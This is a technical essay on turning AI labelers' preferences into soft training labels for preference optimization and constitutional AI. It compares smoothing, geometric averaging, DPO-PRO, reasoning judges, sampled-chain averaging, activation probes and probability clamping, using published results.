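Huang, Sharma and Mao, in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, note that developers usually choose the amount of smoothing by rule of thumb, and propose updating it from the labels and the model's own predictions. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a separate soft label for every pair. They add the log-odds that the annotator is reliable to the log-odds that the policy currently gives the labeled winner. If the annotator is right 90 percent of the time, the soft label is 0.9 when the policy gives the labeled winner a 50 percent chance. It rises to 0.99 when the policy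 gives the winner a 90 percent chance, and falls to 0.32 when the policy gives it only a 5 percent chance. In that last case, training still pushes toward the labeled winner, but with a strength of 0.27 instead of the 0.95 a hard label would produce.

The method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, by up to 7 percentage points. The method is riskier with a single biased AI labeler. A policy that has learned the labeler's bias will agree with the labeler's mistakes, which will make the estimated labels more confident rather than less.

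### Using the label as a weight

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses p to decide how much a pair should count. It multiplies the gap inside the loss by 2p - 1:

L = -ln σ((2p - 1) · β · u)

Here A is the response that the label favors, so p is at least 0.5. A pair labeled 0.5 has no effect, and a pair labeled 1 has the same effect as in ordinary DPO. For labels in between, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, as it does for a hard label, so the label changes how strongly training widens the gap but doesn't set a target size for it.

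The next table shows the pull toward A for a pair labeled 0.7, at three sizes of the current gap. A negative number is a pull back toward B.

| Method | Gap 0 | Gap 0.85 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with the label rounded to 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| DPO with a soft target | 0.20 | 0 | -0.25 |
| Geometric averaging | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Both soft methods start with the same pull. The soft target stops at a gap of 0.85, while geometric averaging continues.

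The researchers compared the three methods on a small PaLM 2 policy, using labels from a large PaLM 2 model averaged over both orders of each response pair. They rounded these labels to get the hard labels. On the original response pairs from three public datasets, most labels for summaries and helpfulness were near 0.5 or above 0.95. They therefore built new pairs that gave more moderate labels, and added a dataset of plans for everyday goals such as going to see a movie. They used the plans to make a "skewed" set with no labels of 0.8 or more, and a "stairs" set in which higher labels are progressively rarer.

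The figures below show how often the trained policy's response beat one from the large PaLM 2 model.

| Training data | Hard labels | Soft target | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, original pairs | 22.9% | 23.1% | 24.4% |
| Helpfulness, original pairs | 84.8% | 83.7% | 86.6% |
| Harmlessness, original pairs | 66.5% | 66.5% | 67.9% |
| Summaries, new pairs | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
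| Helpfulness, new pairs | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmlessness, new pairs | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plans, skewed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plans, stairs | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

The soft target did about as well as hard labels when the labels were mostly extreme, but much worse when they were moderate, by 16 points on the skewed plans. This seems to contradict the result in constitutional AI, where soft targets did clearly better.

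The researchers attribute the problem to a mismatch between fitting preferences and writing text, since a model can do the first well and the second badly. In their toy example, there are 100 possible actions whose reward rises steadily, and the training data clusters around actions 20 and 70. Training on the soft target recovers the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy still most often picks an action near 20, where the reward is low, because that action was common in the data. Their language models always wrote the most probable text, so making a good response more likely would not change the output unless it became the most likely response.

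A simpler explanation may be the size of the reward gaps. Labels below 0.8 keep every gap under 1.39, so at the same β a soft target moves the policy less than a hard label does. Lowering β would also shift the toy policy toward the high-reward actions. But the language models used the same β for hard labels and soft targets, 0.1 on every dataset except the summaries. Geometric averaging used 0.3 on those datasets, after that value worked best in tests on the plans. There was no similar search for the soft target, so the experiment cannot show whether moderate labels are bad targets or only needed a smaller β.

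Another test in the same work, which used each policy's implied rewards to predict the AI labeler's choices between plans, supports soft targets for training a preference model. Ordinary DPO was right on 94 percent of pairs like those in its training data, but on only 62 percent of pairs that included a GPT-4 response and 66 percent of those with a GPT-3.5 response. The soft target had the best average accuracy. Accurate scores on unfamiliar responses are more relevant to constitutional AI than the policy win rates in the table, because constitutional AI uses the labels to train a separate preference model and the developer sets β afterward.

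Geometric averaging beat hard labels by 1.4 to 2.7 points in every setting. The gains are modest and come from one training run per setting, and the same model labeled the data and judged the results. On the plans, its judgments matched people's 81 percent of the time. The gains do suggest that counting confident pairs more heavily helps. For this, the labeler has to rank pairs by difficulty, but its confidence doesn't have to be calibrated.

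### Allowing for error in a soft label

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO-PRO, a method that treats a soft label q as a rough estimate. It allows the true probability to lie anywhere within √(ρ · q(1 - q)) of q, where ρ sets the amount of caution, and trains on whichever value in that range gives the highest loss. If the policy already favors A, that is the lowest value, so with ρ at 0.1, a label of 0.7 becomes 0.56.

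The result is the ordinary soft-label loss plus a penalty proportional to the size of the reward gap. The penalty is heaviest for labels near 0.5, and it changes the target gaps as follows when ρ is 0.1:

| Label | Ordinary gap | Gap with DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.42 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.14 |
| 1 | unbounded | unbounded |

Any label between about 0.35 and 0.65 now leads to no reward gap. For a hard label, q(1 - q) is zero, so the method makes no allowance for error and reduces to plain DPO. Rounding an AI labeler's probabilities to 0 or 1 therefore removes that allowance. If only hard labels are available, Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing them slightly first.

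They trained a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback, a collection of 60,000 comparisons, with soft labels from a reward model. To simulate errors, they mixed each label with its opposite. The table gives the share of responses that the reward model scored above the dataset's preferred response.

| Method | No noise | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DrDPO, an earlier robust method | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
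| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

DPO-PRO did best without noise and with heavy noise, but both alternatives beat it at 30 percent noise. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses instead, DPO-PRO led only at 60 percent noise. At that level, more than half of each label is flipped, so a label of 0.9 becomes 0.42 and the training data on average favors the worse response. A more cautious method does less damage because it learns less from that data.

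In a second experiment, the labels came from asking an AI judge about each pair ten times. The task was to write reward functions for choosing which mothers a health program in India should call. Without added noise, DPO won 55 percent of comparisons against the reward functions in the training data, and DPO-PRO won 35 percent. With 30 percent noise, DPO fell to 45 percent and DPO-PRO rose to 64 percent. Corrupting the labels should not improve a method by 29 points, so much of the difference may come from variation between training runs.

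## Reasoning before the verdict

A feedback model can write out its reasons before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. This often helps it pick the better response. But a model that has just argued for one response labels it with a probability close to 1, so a near tie can end up with the same reward gap as a clear win.

### Two ways to ask for reasons

To get labels with reasoning, Bai and colleagues replaced the pretrained feedback model with a chat model that they had trained on human feedback about helpfulness alone, because the chat model typically wrote better reasoning. They also rewrote the question as a chat. The user's message contains the conversation, the principle and the two options. The assistant's reply begins with "Let's think step-by-step", a phrase from earlier work on prompting, and the model writes the rest. Several handwritten examples in the same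 format, each with its own reasoning, come before this chat.

The labels with and without reasoning therefore come from different models as well as different prompts, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Bai and colleagues wanted reasoning to improve the labels and also to let people read why the labeler had chosen a response.

Lee and colleagues split the task into two steps. They first replace the end of the prompt with a request to explain which response is better, and the labeler writes an explanation of up to 512 tokens. They then add this explanation to the original prompt, followed by the usual ending, such as "Preferred Summary=", and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. The verdict always follows this ending, so it doesn't have to be extracted from the explanation. They repeat both steps with the responses in the opposite order, so each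 label is based on two explanations.

The explanations were short, averaging about 61 tokens with the detailed summary prompt, and some contained little reasoning. In one published example, the labeler compares two summaries of a post by someone who worries about a girlfriend starting college. Its explanation opens with "Summary 2 is better" and only then gives reasons, so the reasons could not improve the verdict. One of them, that the other summary says the girlfriend has graduated, is false. When the prompt included a worked example, the labeler copied its structure and scored each summary on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality before choosing.

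### Why the probability goes to 0 or 1

A labeler that reasons could write many different chains of thought about the same pair. Its full judgment is a sum over all of them:

P(A) = Σ P(chain) · P(A given chain)

P(chain) is the probability that the labeler writes a particular chain, and P(A given chain) is the probability that it then answers (A). Suppose seven in ten of the chains it might write favor A and the other three favor B. After a chain that favors A, it answers (A) with probability 0.99, and after a chain that favors B, with probability 0.01. The sum is

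P(A) = 0.7 · 0.99 + 0.3 · 0.01 = 0.696

or about 0.70. A developer who samples one chain and reads the probability after it never sees this number, only 0.99 or 0.01.

The labeler's uncertainty has moved from the last token to the choice of chain. Once the text says that option (A) is better, the labeler almost just copies that answer into the final letter, so the letter's probability mostly measures how plainly the text names a winner. Bai and colleagues give the same explanation for their extreme labels, and conclude that they could not have gotten soft labels directly without sampling several chains per comparison. A chain that ended with "the two are about equal" might leave the letter uncertain, but their labeler's chains typically named an option.

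The sum can also differ from the probability the labeler would give if it answered immediately. Reasoning may reveal an error the labeler would otherwise miss, and most chains will then favor a response that the immediate answer does not.

The distinction also matters for training judges. According to *CompassJudger-2* (2025), which describes a model trained specifically to judge, ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the right verdict after one fixed chain. Reinforcement learning comes closer to raising the verdict's probability summed over all possible chains, because it trains the judge on many chains that the judge generates itself.

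### Training on one chain per pair

If the labeler samples its chain at a temperature of 1, the resulting label is an unbiased estimate of the sum. It is 0.99 seven times in ten and 0.01 three times in ten, which averages 0.696. Over many similar pairs, these labels therefore train the preference model toward the same reward gap, 0.83 points, as a soft label of 0.696 would. At that gap, each label of 0.99 widens the gap with a strength of 0.29 and each label of 0.01 narrows it with a strength of 0.69, so seven of the first and three of the second cancel out.

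So in principle, a developer can let the labeler reason before its verdict and still get the right reward gaps from one chain of reasoning per pair, but several things can go wrong in practice.

The labels in this example are noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.45, and constitutional AI had only one comparison per provocative prompt. The noise averages out only where the preference model treats many pairs alike. If the model memorizes individual pairs, it learns a gap of 4.6 points in favor of A on seven of the ten and the same gap in favor of B on the other three. Repeated passes through the data make memorization easier, and Lee and colleagues trained their preference models for two to three passes.

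Noise alone is a weak objection, though, because a human comparison is also a single draw, and developers have trained preference models on human comparisons for years. Noise also does not obviously explain why the policies Bai and colleagues trained on unadjusted labels gave more extreme responses.

Greedy decoding, which Lee and colleagues used by default, causes a more serious problem. It chooses the most probable token at every step, equivalent to a temperature of 0, so the labeler writes one fixed chain of reasoning instead of sampling from the possible chains. If that chain favors A whenever 70 percent of the possible chains do, every such pair gets a label of 0.99, and the labels have the same defect as rounded ones.

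The greedy chain can disagree with the majority of chains. Suppose the labeler opens with a remark about numbering 40 percent of the time and then favors B. It opens with each of three other remarks 20 percent of the time and then favors A. Summing over the chains gives A a probability of about 0.6, but the greedy chain favors B because it starts with the most likely opening, the remark about numbering.

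A temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical verdicts either. *Pinned and Still Unstable* found that, at this setting, verdicts from judges on a commercial cloud service varied between identical runs by 5 to 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by about 40 percent on close calls. This variation comes from how the service runs the model and may not match the labeler's own uncertainty.

The sum itself may also be overconfident. If the labeler is biased toward longer answers, nearly all of its chains may favor the longer response, and the sum will be close to 1 whether or not that response is better. Training on human feedback could make a model's arguments too one-sided, just as it makes token probabilities too extreme. Sampling at a temperature of 1 doesn't correct these errors, because it reproduces the labeler's own distribution over chains.

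### When reasoning improves the choice

Reasoning would be worth some trouble with the labels if it made the labeler more accurate. Bai and colleagues tested this on their 438 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They compared models of different sizes, with and without reasoning, against preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Reasoning significantly improved the larger models' accuracy. The largest model had 52 billion parameters, and the trend suggested that somewhat larger models would match the preference models.

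Lee and colleagues measured agreement with human labels on three tasks. The table gives the percentage without reasoning, then with it, for otherwise matched prompts.

| Preamble | Worked examples | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 76.1 → 77.5 | 67.8 → 69.1 | 69.4 → 70.6 |
| Detailed | 0 | 77.4 → 78.0 | 67.6 → 67.8 | 70.1 → 70.1 |
| Detailed | 1 | 76.2 → 77.4 | 67.6 → 67.4 | 71.5 → 69.9 |
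| Detailed | 2 | 76.3 → 76.8 | 67.3 → 67.4 | 71.6 → 69.2 |

Reasoning helped a little with summaries under every prompt. It also helped on the other tasks with the short preamble, but not with the detailed one. With two worked examples, it lowered the harmlessness score by 2.4 points, the largest change in the table and about three times the standard error of a single figure. The best harmlessness result, 72.1 percent, came from a short prompt with two examples and no reasoning. This is some evidence against using reasoning for this kind of judgment, as constitutional AI did, although it used a different model and different principles.

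Wang and colleagues found that reasoning concentrated the judge's probability on fewer scores and lowered accuracy in most settings where the judge gave scores. Without reasoning, a judge might give 7 the highest probability for both responses but put more of the remaining probability on 8 for one and on 6 for the other. If it first writes that each response is good but flawed and deserves a 7, nearly all the probability goes to 7 for both, which removes the difference between them.

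When the labeler compares two responses, a narrower distribution matters if its preference changes with the order in which they are shown. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 for the same response average to 0.65, which still favors that response, while 0.99 and 0.01 average to 0.5, which favors neither.

However, reasoning helped small judges choose between two responses. When Llama-3.1-8B could also declare a tie, its accuracy on RewardBench was 66.3 percent without reasoning and 73.2 percent with it, using the mean over both orders.

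These results conflict less than they seem to. Bai and colleagues saw the gain in their larger models and Wang and colleagues in their small ones, but an 8-billion-parameter chat model from 2024 probably reasons better than much larger models from 2022. Reasoning can help only if the model reasons well enough to reach correct conclusions and would not have reached them without it. The smallest models of 2022 would fail the first condition. GPT-4o had little room to improve on RewardBench, where it was right 90.5 percent of the time without reasoning.

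The effect of reasoning also depends on the task. A labeler can check a summary's claims against the original post, so writing out the check may expose an error. Judging which of two refusals is less harmful may depend more on a general impression. The losses Wang and colleagues found came mostly from scoring, where much of the information that reasoning removes is in the small differences between probabilities.

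Lee et al. and Wang et al. both used greedy chains for these comparisons, so their results show how good the labeler's most likely argument is but provide little evidence about the sum over all its arguments.

### Averaging several chains

A developer can estimate the sum by sampling several chains for each pair and averaging the probabilities that follow them. In the example with a sum of 0.70, five chains reduce the standard deviation of the label from 0.45 to 0.20, and sixteen reduce it to 0.11. With five chains, there is still a 17 percent chance that they all agree, which leaves the label at 0.99 or 0.01.

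Bai and colleagues tried five chains on their 438 questions and found a further small gain in accuracy, but it is hard to assess because they show it only in a plot. If accuracy was around 85 percent, each method's score would have a standard error of 1.7 points. The difference between the methods is somewhat more reliable than that suggests because they were tested on the same questions.

Lee and colleagues got the opposite result on summaries. One greedy chain in each order agreed with the human label 78.0 percent of the time. Averaging sixteen sampled chains lowered agreement to 76.2 percent at temperature 0.3, 75.1 at 0.5, 74.0 at 0.7 and 72.8 at 1.0.

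That is a loss of 5.2 points, but averaging is probably not the cause. Using four chains instead of sixteen changed the results by at most 0.4 points, so the noise left after averaging already had little effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that sampling produces worse explanations than greedy decoding. In their example, the labeler compares two summaries of a post about adopted kittens that turned out to have a parasite. At a temperature of 1, its explanation attributes the mention of the parasite to the wrong summary, and it picks that summary. Lee and colleagues do not report results for a single chain sampled at a temperature of 1, which would have separated the effects of temperature and averaging. Bai and colleagues compared using five sampled chains with using one, which is closer to a test of averaging.

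Lee and colleagues also drew each token from only the 40 most likely ones. This removes some odd continuations, but it also makes even their chains of thought at a temperature of 1 not exactly unbiased draws.

Agreement ignores how confident a label is, so the averaged labels could still be better as probabilities. Suppose, leaving aside the averaging over orders, that every greedy label gives its favored response 0.99 and is right 78 percent of the time. The Brier score is then 0.216. Labels that always give 0.728 and are right 72.8 percent of the time have a better score, 0.198. The averaged labels would score better still if they were also more confident on easy pairs than on hard ones. Lee and colleagues did not measure calibration, so their result is a reason to expect that averaging at high temperature picks winners less accurately, but it does not show whether the soft labels are worse.

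Sampling does not always make the average worse. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 at a temperature of 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The mean score ranked the responses about equally well at each temperature, so averaging removed the noise that higher temperatures added. However, the responses came from three widely separated levels, which makes them much easier to rank than two similar summaries.

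### What more samples can and cannot fix

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) splits a judge's ranking errors into variance, which comes from sampling, and bias, which is the same in every sample. Averaging removes only the variance. As the judge used more computation, variance fell steadily while some bias remained.

The same split applies to a single label. Suppose the labeler's sum is 0.7 but the correct probability is 0.5. The expected squared error of a label averaged over n chains is then about

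0.04 + 0.20 / n

The first term is the squared difference between 0.7 and 0.5, and the second is the sampling variance. The first few chains reduce the error most, from 0.24 with one chain to 0.08 with five and 0.05 with sixteen. No number of chains brings it below 0.04.

In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, variance fell more slowly when the judge compared similar candidates than when it compared random ones. Constitutional AI drew both responses in each pair from the same model for the same prompt. Many of its pairs were therefore probably similar and would have needed more chains than average.

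Studies of other judging tasks found similar results. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges that check whether an AI agent's work meets a list of requirements. Majority votes over repeated judgments helped, with diminishing returns. The gains were modest for research tasks and larger for coding, where single judgments were less stable. Voting removed sampling noise but could not correct mistakes that the judge made every time. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) uses panels of models to find errors in long chains of reasoning. It attributes most of its accuracy gain to independent sampling, and panels helped even when every panelist was the same model. Finding an error is a more objective task than choosing the better of two responses, so the benefit for preference labels could be smaller.

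The number of chains a developer needs depends on the purpose. *The Coin Flip Judge?* asked two small OpenAI judges, neither a reasoning model, for 50 verdicts on each of 29 pairs. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts went against the majority. But for each judge, no more than 4 to 6 percent did so on half the pairs, while more than 20 percent did so on over a quarter of the pairs. On average, eleven verdicts were enough to recover the majority of the 50 with 95 percent probability. A soft label also needs the size of the majority, and a share estimated from eleven verdicts can have a standard error of 0.15. Most pairs seem to have a clear majority, so a developer could save money by drawing a few chains for every pair and more only where those chains disagree.

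Sampling several chains per comparison can be expensive. Five chains for each of constitutional AI's comparisons would have required about 914,000 chains, or twice that in both orders. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that one AI label with reasoning, in both orders, cost about 6 cents at GPT-4 prices, and a human label about 67 cents. Sixteen chains in each order would have cost about 91 cents, more than the human label. Prices have since fallen a lot, and processing the prompt once and reusing it for all the chains reduces the cost further.

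A chain can also end with a probability, which is more informative than a letter. *Joint Consistency* (2026) asks a judge to estimate the probability that one solution is better than another, and defines the judge's preference as the average of this estimate over its possible replies. If a chain ends with "60 percent", the developer learns that the argument was weak, which "(A)" alone would not show. Fewer chains may then be enough if the stated probabilities are reasonably calibrated.

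Ties complicate the averaging. Suppose a judge returns four verdicts for A, one for B and five ties on one pair, and eight for A and two for B on another. A majority vote calls the first pair a tie and the second a win for A. If the developer ignores ties, both pairs get a label of 0.8, although the judge found the first pair much closer. Counting each tie as half a win gives 0.65 and 0.8. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, address this for judges that reason before each verdict. They use a version of the Bradley-Terry formula, due to Roger Davidson, that includes ties:

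P(tie) = ν · √(s_A · s_B) / (s_A + s_B + ν · √(s_A · s_B))

s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two responses, and ν sets how readily the judge calls a tie. Ties are most likely when the strengths are equal, so a high share of ties is evidence that the two responses are close in strength. With ν set to 1, the best fit to the example gives A a 72 percent chance of beating B on the first pair and an 89 percent chance on the second, excluding ties. The method uses both the margin among the decisive verdicts and the share of verdicts that were decisive.

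### Reading confidence from the judge's activations

A linear probe can produce a graded label from a single chain of reasoning. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had judges reason, describe their uncertainty in words and then give a verdict. They recorded each judge's activations at the last token and trained a linear model to predict from them whether the verdict was right. The training minimized the Brier score, and activations from the middle layers worked best.

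The probe outputs a probability that the verdict is correct, which a developer can convert into a label. If the judge picks B and the probe gives 0.7, the label for B is 0.7. An ideal probe would also correct for the noise from sampling one chain. If A is better with probability 0.7, the probe would give 0.7 after a chain that favors A and 0.3 after a chain that favors B, so A's label would be 0.7 in both cases.

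Radharapu and colleagues trained the probes on about 10,000 human preferences and 13,000 pairs with one correct response. They compared the probes with the judge's stated confidence and with the share of ten sampled verdicts that agreed with the majority. The table gives the expected calibration error on held-out human preferences. The J1 judges are versions of the same models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to think before judging.

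| Judge | Stated confidence | Vote of ten | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.166 | 0.143 | 0.093 |
| Llama 70B | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.066 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.120 | 0.197 | 0.039 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.195 | 0.069 | 0.072 |

The votes are the best available evidence on whether the sum over chains is calibrated, and they suggest that calibration varies by model. For the Qwen judges, the votes worked about as well as the probe but took roughly ten times the compute. For most of the Llama judges, they did worse than asking the judge for a number. On JudgeBench, the votes were overconfident for Llama and underconfident for Qwen. These figures do not measure the sum exactly, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, where they got the best results. Taking the majority's share of ten votes also exaggerates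 confidence slightly. If a judge is evenly split, the larger side gets 62 percent of ten votes on average.

The probes had the lowest calibration error on JudgeBench for all six judges, although they weren't trained on any of its data. On RewardBench they were poorly calibrated, with errors of 0.067 to 0.190, compared with 0.007 to 0.078 for stated confidence. RewardBench is easier, so the judges were right more often than the probes predicted, and their high stated confidence happened to roughly match their accuracy. A probe, like any correction fitted to labeled data, can be miscalibrated on a different mix of pairs from the one it was trained on.

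A probe with low calibration error can also be poor at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, Radharapu and colleagues measured how often a right verdict received more confidence than a wrong one, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. The probes scored between 52 and 71 percent, depending on the judge. Stated confidence scored within about two points of the probe for most of the seven judges tested, and higher than the probe for one. Measures based on the highest token probability scored no better than 52 percent for five of the seven, which fits the idea that a reasoning judge's token probabilities carry little information about its uncertainty.

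Much of the probes' advantage therefore comes from setting the right average level of confidence. A developer could probably get part of the same benefit by asking the judge to state its confidence and rescaling that number on pairs with known answers. The probe needs such pairs too, along with access to the judge's activations, which rules out most commercial models. If the judge is trained further, the developer may have to refit the probe.

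A probe can also predict the better response without using the verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested this with 50 open judges on eight preference datasets, but did not focus on judges that reason first. The gain was largest on LLMBar, a benchmark where the response that looks better is deliberately the worse one. The judges' verdicts, averaged over both response orders, were right 45.6 percent of the time, and the probes were right 84.6 percent of the time. Some of this gain came from learning that shorter responses win on that benchmark, but the probes still reached 68.6 percent after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features.

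The gains were much smaller or absent on the kinds of comparison that constitutional AI is used to label. On the safety comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF, accuracy rose from 60.8 to 64.7 percent. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the probes were less accurate than the averaged verdicts, at 55.5 percent compared with 58.2 percent. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the benefit across the eight datasets closely tracked how well response length predicted the human label, and length had almost no predictive value on Anthropic's data.

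## Clamping probabilities to a moderate range

Clamping moves any probability outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. For the 40-60 percent range that Bai and colleagues settled on, the formula is

clamp(p) = min(0.6, max(0.4, p))

A label of 0.99 becomes 0.6, a label of 0.01 becomes 0.4, and a label of 0.55 stays the same. The range is symmetric around 0.5, so the labels for the two responses still add up to 1.

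For the two Roman outlines, the label for B falls from 0.99 to 0.6, which is about what the labeler's reasoning supports. But if one reply recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and the other a safe one, the label for the safe reply also falls from 0.99 to 0.6. After reasoning, nearly all of a labeler's probabilities lie outside the range of 0.4 to 0.6, so clamping changes them to one of those two values. Like hard labels, these clamped labels show only which reply the labeler preferred, but they have a much weaker effect on training.

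### The reported effects

Bai and colleagues write that clamping the probabilities to 20-80 percent "slightly improved results" and that clamping to 40-60 percent, the range they used for the paper's main results, improved them further. They describe the resulting behavior as better and more robust, and say that without clamping the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

These remarks are qualitative, and Bai and colleagues publish no comparison of clamped and unclamped labels. They do publish crowdworkers' ratings of policies trained on labels produced with and without reasoning, but those policies also differ in the feedback model, the prompt and the clamp, so the ratings don't isolate the clamp's effect.

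Narrowing the range must eventually stop helping, because at 50-50 every harmlessness label would be 0.5 and the preference model would learn to score all harmful and harmless responses alike. Bai and colleagues report no results for ranges narrower than 40-60, so 40-60 is the best of the three settings they mention but may not be the best possible.

### What clamping does to the scores

The loss for a single comparison is lowest when the reward gap equals the label's log-odds. Clamping labels to 40-60% therefore limits the target gap to 0.41 points, and clamping to 20-80% limits it to 1.39, compared with 4.60 for a label of 99%. The next table shows how strongly a label widens the gap at different stages of training. Negative numbers mean the label narrows the gap.

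| Label | Gap 0 | Gap 0.41 | Gap 1.39 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | -0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0 | -0.20 | -0.35 |

At the start of training, a clamped label of 0.6 has a fifth of the effect of a hard label. Once the preferred reply's score leads by more than 0.41, the label reduces that lead instead of increasing it. For example, if training on other comparisons has put the safe reply about the medicine three points ahead, another correct label of 0.6 for that reply reduces its lead.

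Clamping limits the score gap implied by a single comparison, not the whole range of scores. Suppose eleven responses are ranked by quality, the labeler compares only neighbors, and the better response in each pair gets a label of 0.6. Each step is worth 0.41 points, so the ten steps add up to 4.1. The preference model then predicts that the best response would beat the worst 98 percent of the time, although no label was above 0.6.

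Constitutional AI used only one pair per prompt, so its comparisons did not form such chains. But the preference model can add up the effects of features in a similar way. If an apology, an expression of sympathy and a warning each win their comparisons with labels of 0.6, a response with all three may score 1.2 points above one with none. A policy can learn to write responses that combine many such features, even if the labeler never saw a response that did.

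The total range of scores depends on which pairs the labeler compares. If it compared every possible pair among the eleven responses and gave each winner 0.6, the best fit would put the top response only about 0.7 points above the bottom one, because the comparisons between distant responses would pull their scores together. Constitutional AI took each pair from one model answering one prompt, so most pairs were probably closer to neighbors than to opposite extremes.

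### Does clamping repair calibration?

Bai and colleagues introduce clamping right after noting that labels given after reasoning are not well calibrated. Clamped labels can be badly calibrated too. If the labeler picks the better response in 90 percent of similar pairs, the better response gets 0.6 nine times in ten and 0.4 otherwise. The average target is

0.9 · 0.6 + 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.58

The clamped labels correspond to a reward gap of 0.32 points, whereas a calibrated label of 0.9 would give 2.20. Unclamped labels of 0.99 and 0.01 would average 0.89 over the same pairs, which gives a gap of 2.11. If the preference model treats these pairs alike, it gets closer to the right gap without the clamp.

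Clamping can improve calibration if the labeler is less accurate. The table gives the expected calibration error when every label has a confidence of 0.99 before clamping.

| Labeler's accuracy | No clamp | 20-80 | 40-60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The 40-60 range is better calibrated than 20-80 only if the labeler is right less than 70 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues' labeler agreed with human harmlessness labels about 70 percent of the time, but some of the disagreements were probably human errors. Calibration might therefore explain part of the gain over unclamped labels, but it doesn't explain the further gain from 20-80 to 40-60 well. Even where clamping gets the average confidence right, it gives the same label to pairs that are close calls and pairs with a clear winner.

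A developer who wants calibrated labels can instead fit a correction to known answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained language models on math problems, using a judge's probability that an answer is correct as the reward. The judge was overconfident on hard problems, where its probabilities averaged 0.28 but only 17 percent of answers were correct. On the full training set it was slightly underconfident. The proposed fix for the hard problems is to recalibrate the judge on about a hundred labeled answers. Clamping probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 would make the error on hard problems worse, because no probability could be below 0.4. Comparisons in random order don't have that problem, because their average is 0.5 by design, but they can also need different corrections for easy and hard cases.

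### Weaker rewards

If clamping helped for a reason other than calibration, the simplest explanation is that it weakened the reward. With smaller gaps between scores, changing the policy increases the reward less, so the policy may still be fairly moderate when training stops.

This explanation depends on how long training runs. With the very small KL penalty in Anthropic's runs, training to the optimum would eliminate the losing response even with a label of 0.6, so a weaker reward can only delay extreme responses. Many algorithms also normalize rewards, which removes the delay. If only the scale of the reward mattered, Bai and colleagues could have multiplied the scores by a constant or stopped training earlier, without changing any labels.

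There is some evidence that moderate labels produce weaker preference models. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) reimplemented constitutional AI's labeling with LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, using the original question format without worked examples or reasoning, and trained on the normalized probabilities. They compared this with their own method, which generates one response from a prompt encouraging a trait and another from a prompt discouraging it, then hard-labels the first as the winner.

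The table shows how the resulting preference models did on 2,000 human-labeled comparisons. The probability is the average each model gave to the response people preferred.

| Labels | Labeler or writer | Harmlessness accuracy | Probability | Helpfulness accuracy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, from an AI labeler | 7B | 35.6% | 0.492 | 60.6% | 0.508 |
| Hard, from paired prompts | 7B | 52.4% | 0.516 | 64.4% | 0.601 |
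| Soft, from an AI labeler | 30B | 45.7% | 0.489 | 66.2% | 0.551 |
| Hard, from paired prompts | 30B | 55.9% | 0.542 | 66.7% | 0.628 |

The clearest comparison is on helpfulness with the 30-billion-parameter model. The two preference models were almost equally accurate, but the one trained on hard labels made stronger predictions. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels, although the two methods also used different response pairs.

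The weaker preference model was still useful. People compared the two helpfulness policies on an eight-point scale, and the policy trained with hard labels averaged 4.51, while the other averaged 4.49. Yang and colleagues tuned the length of reinforcement learning and the KL penalty, which may have compensated for the smaller gaps. This fits the idea that a uniformly weaker reward matters little if the developer adjusts the rest of the training.

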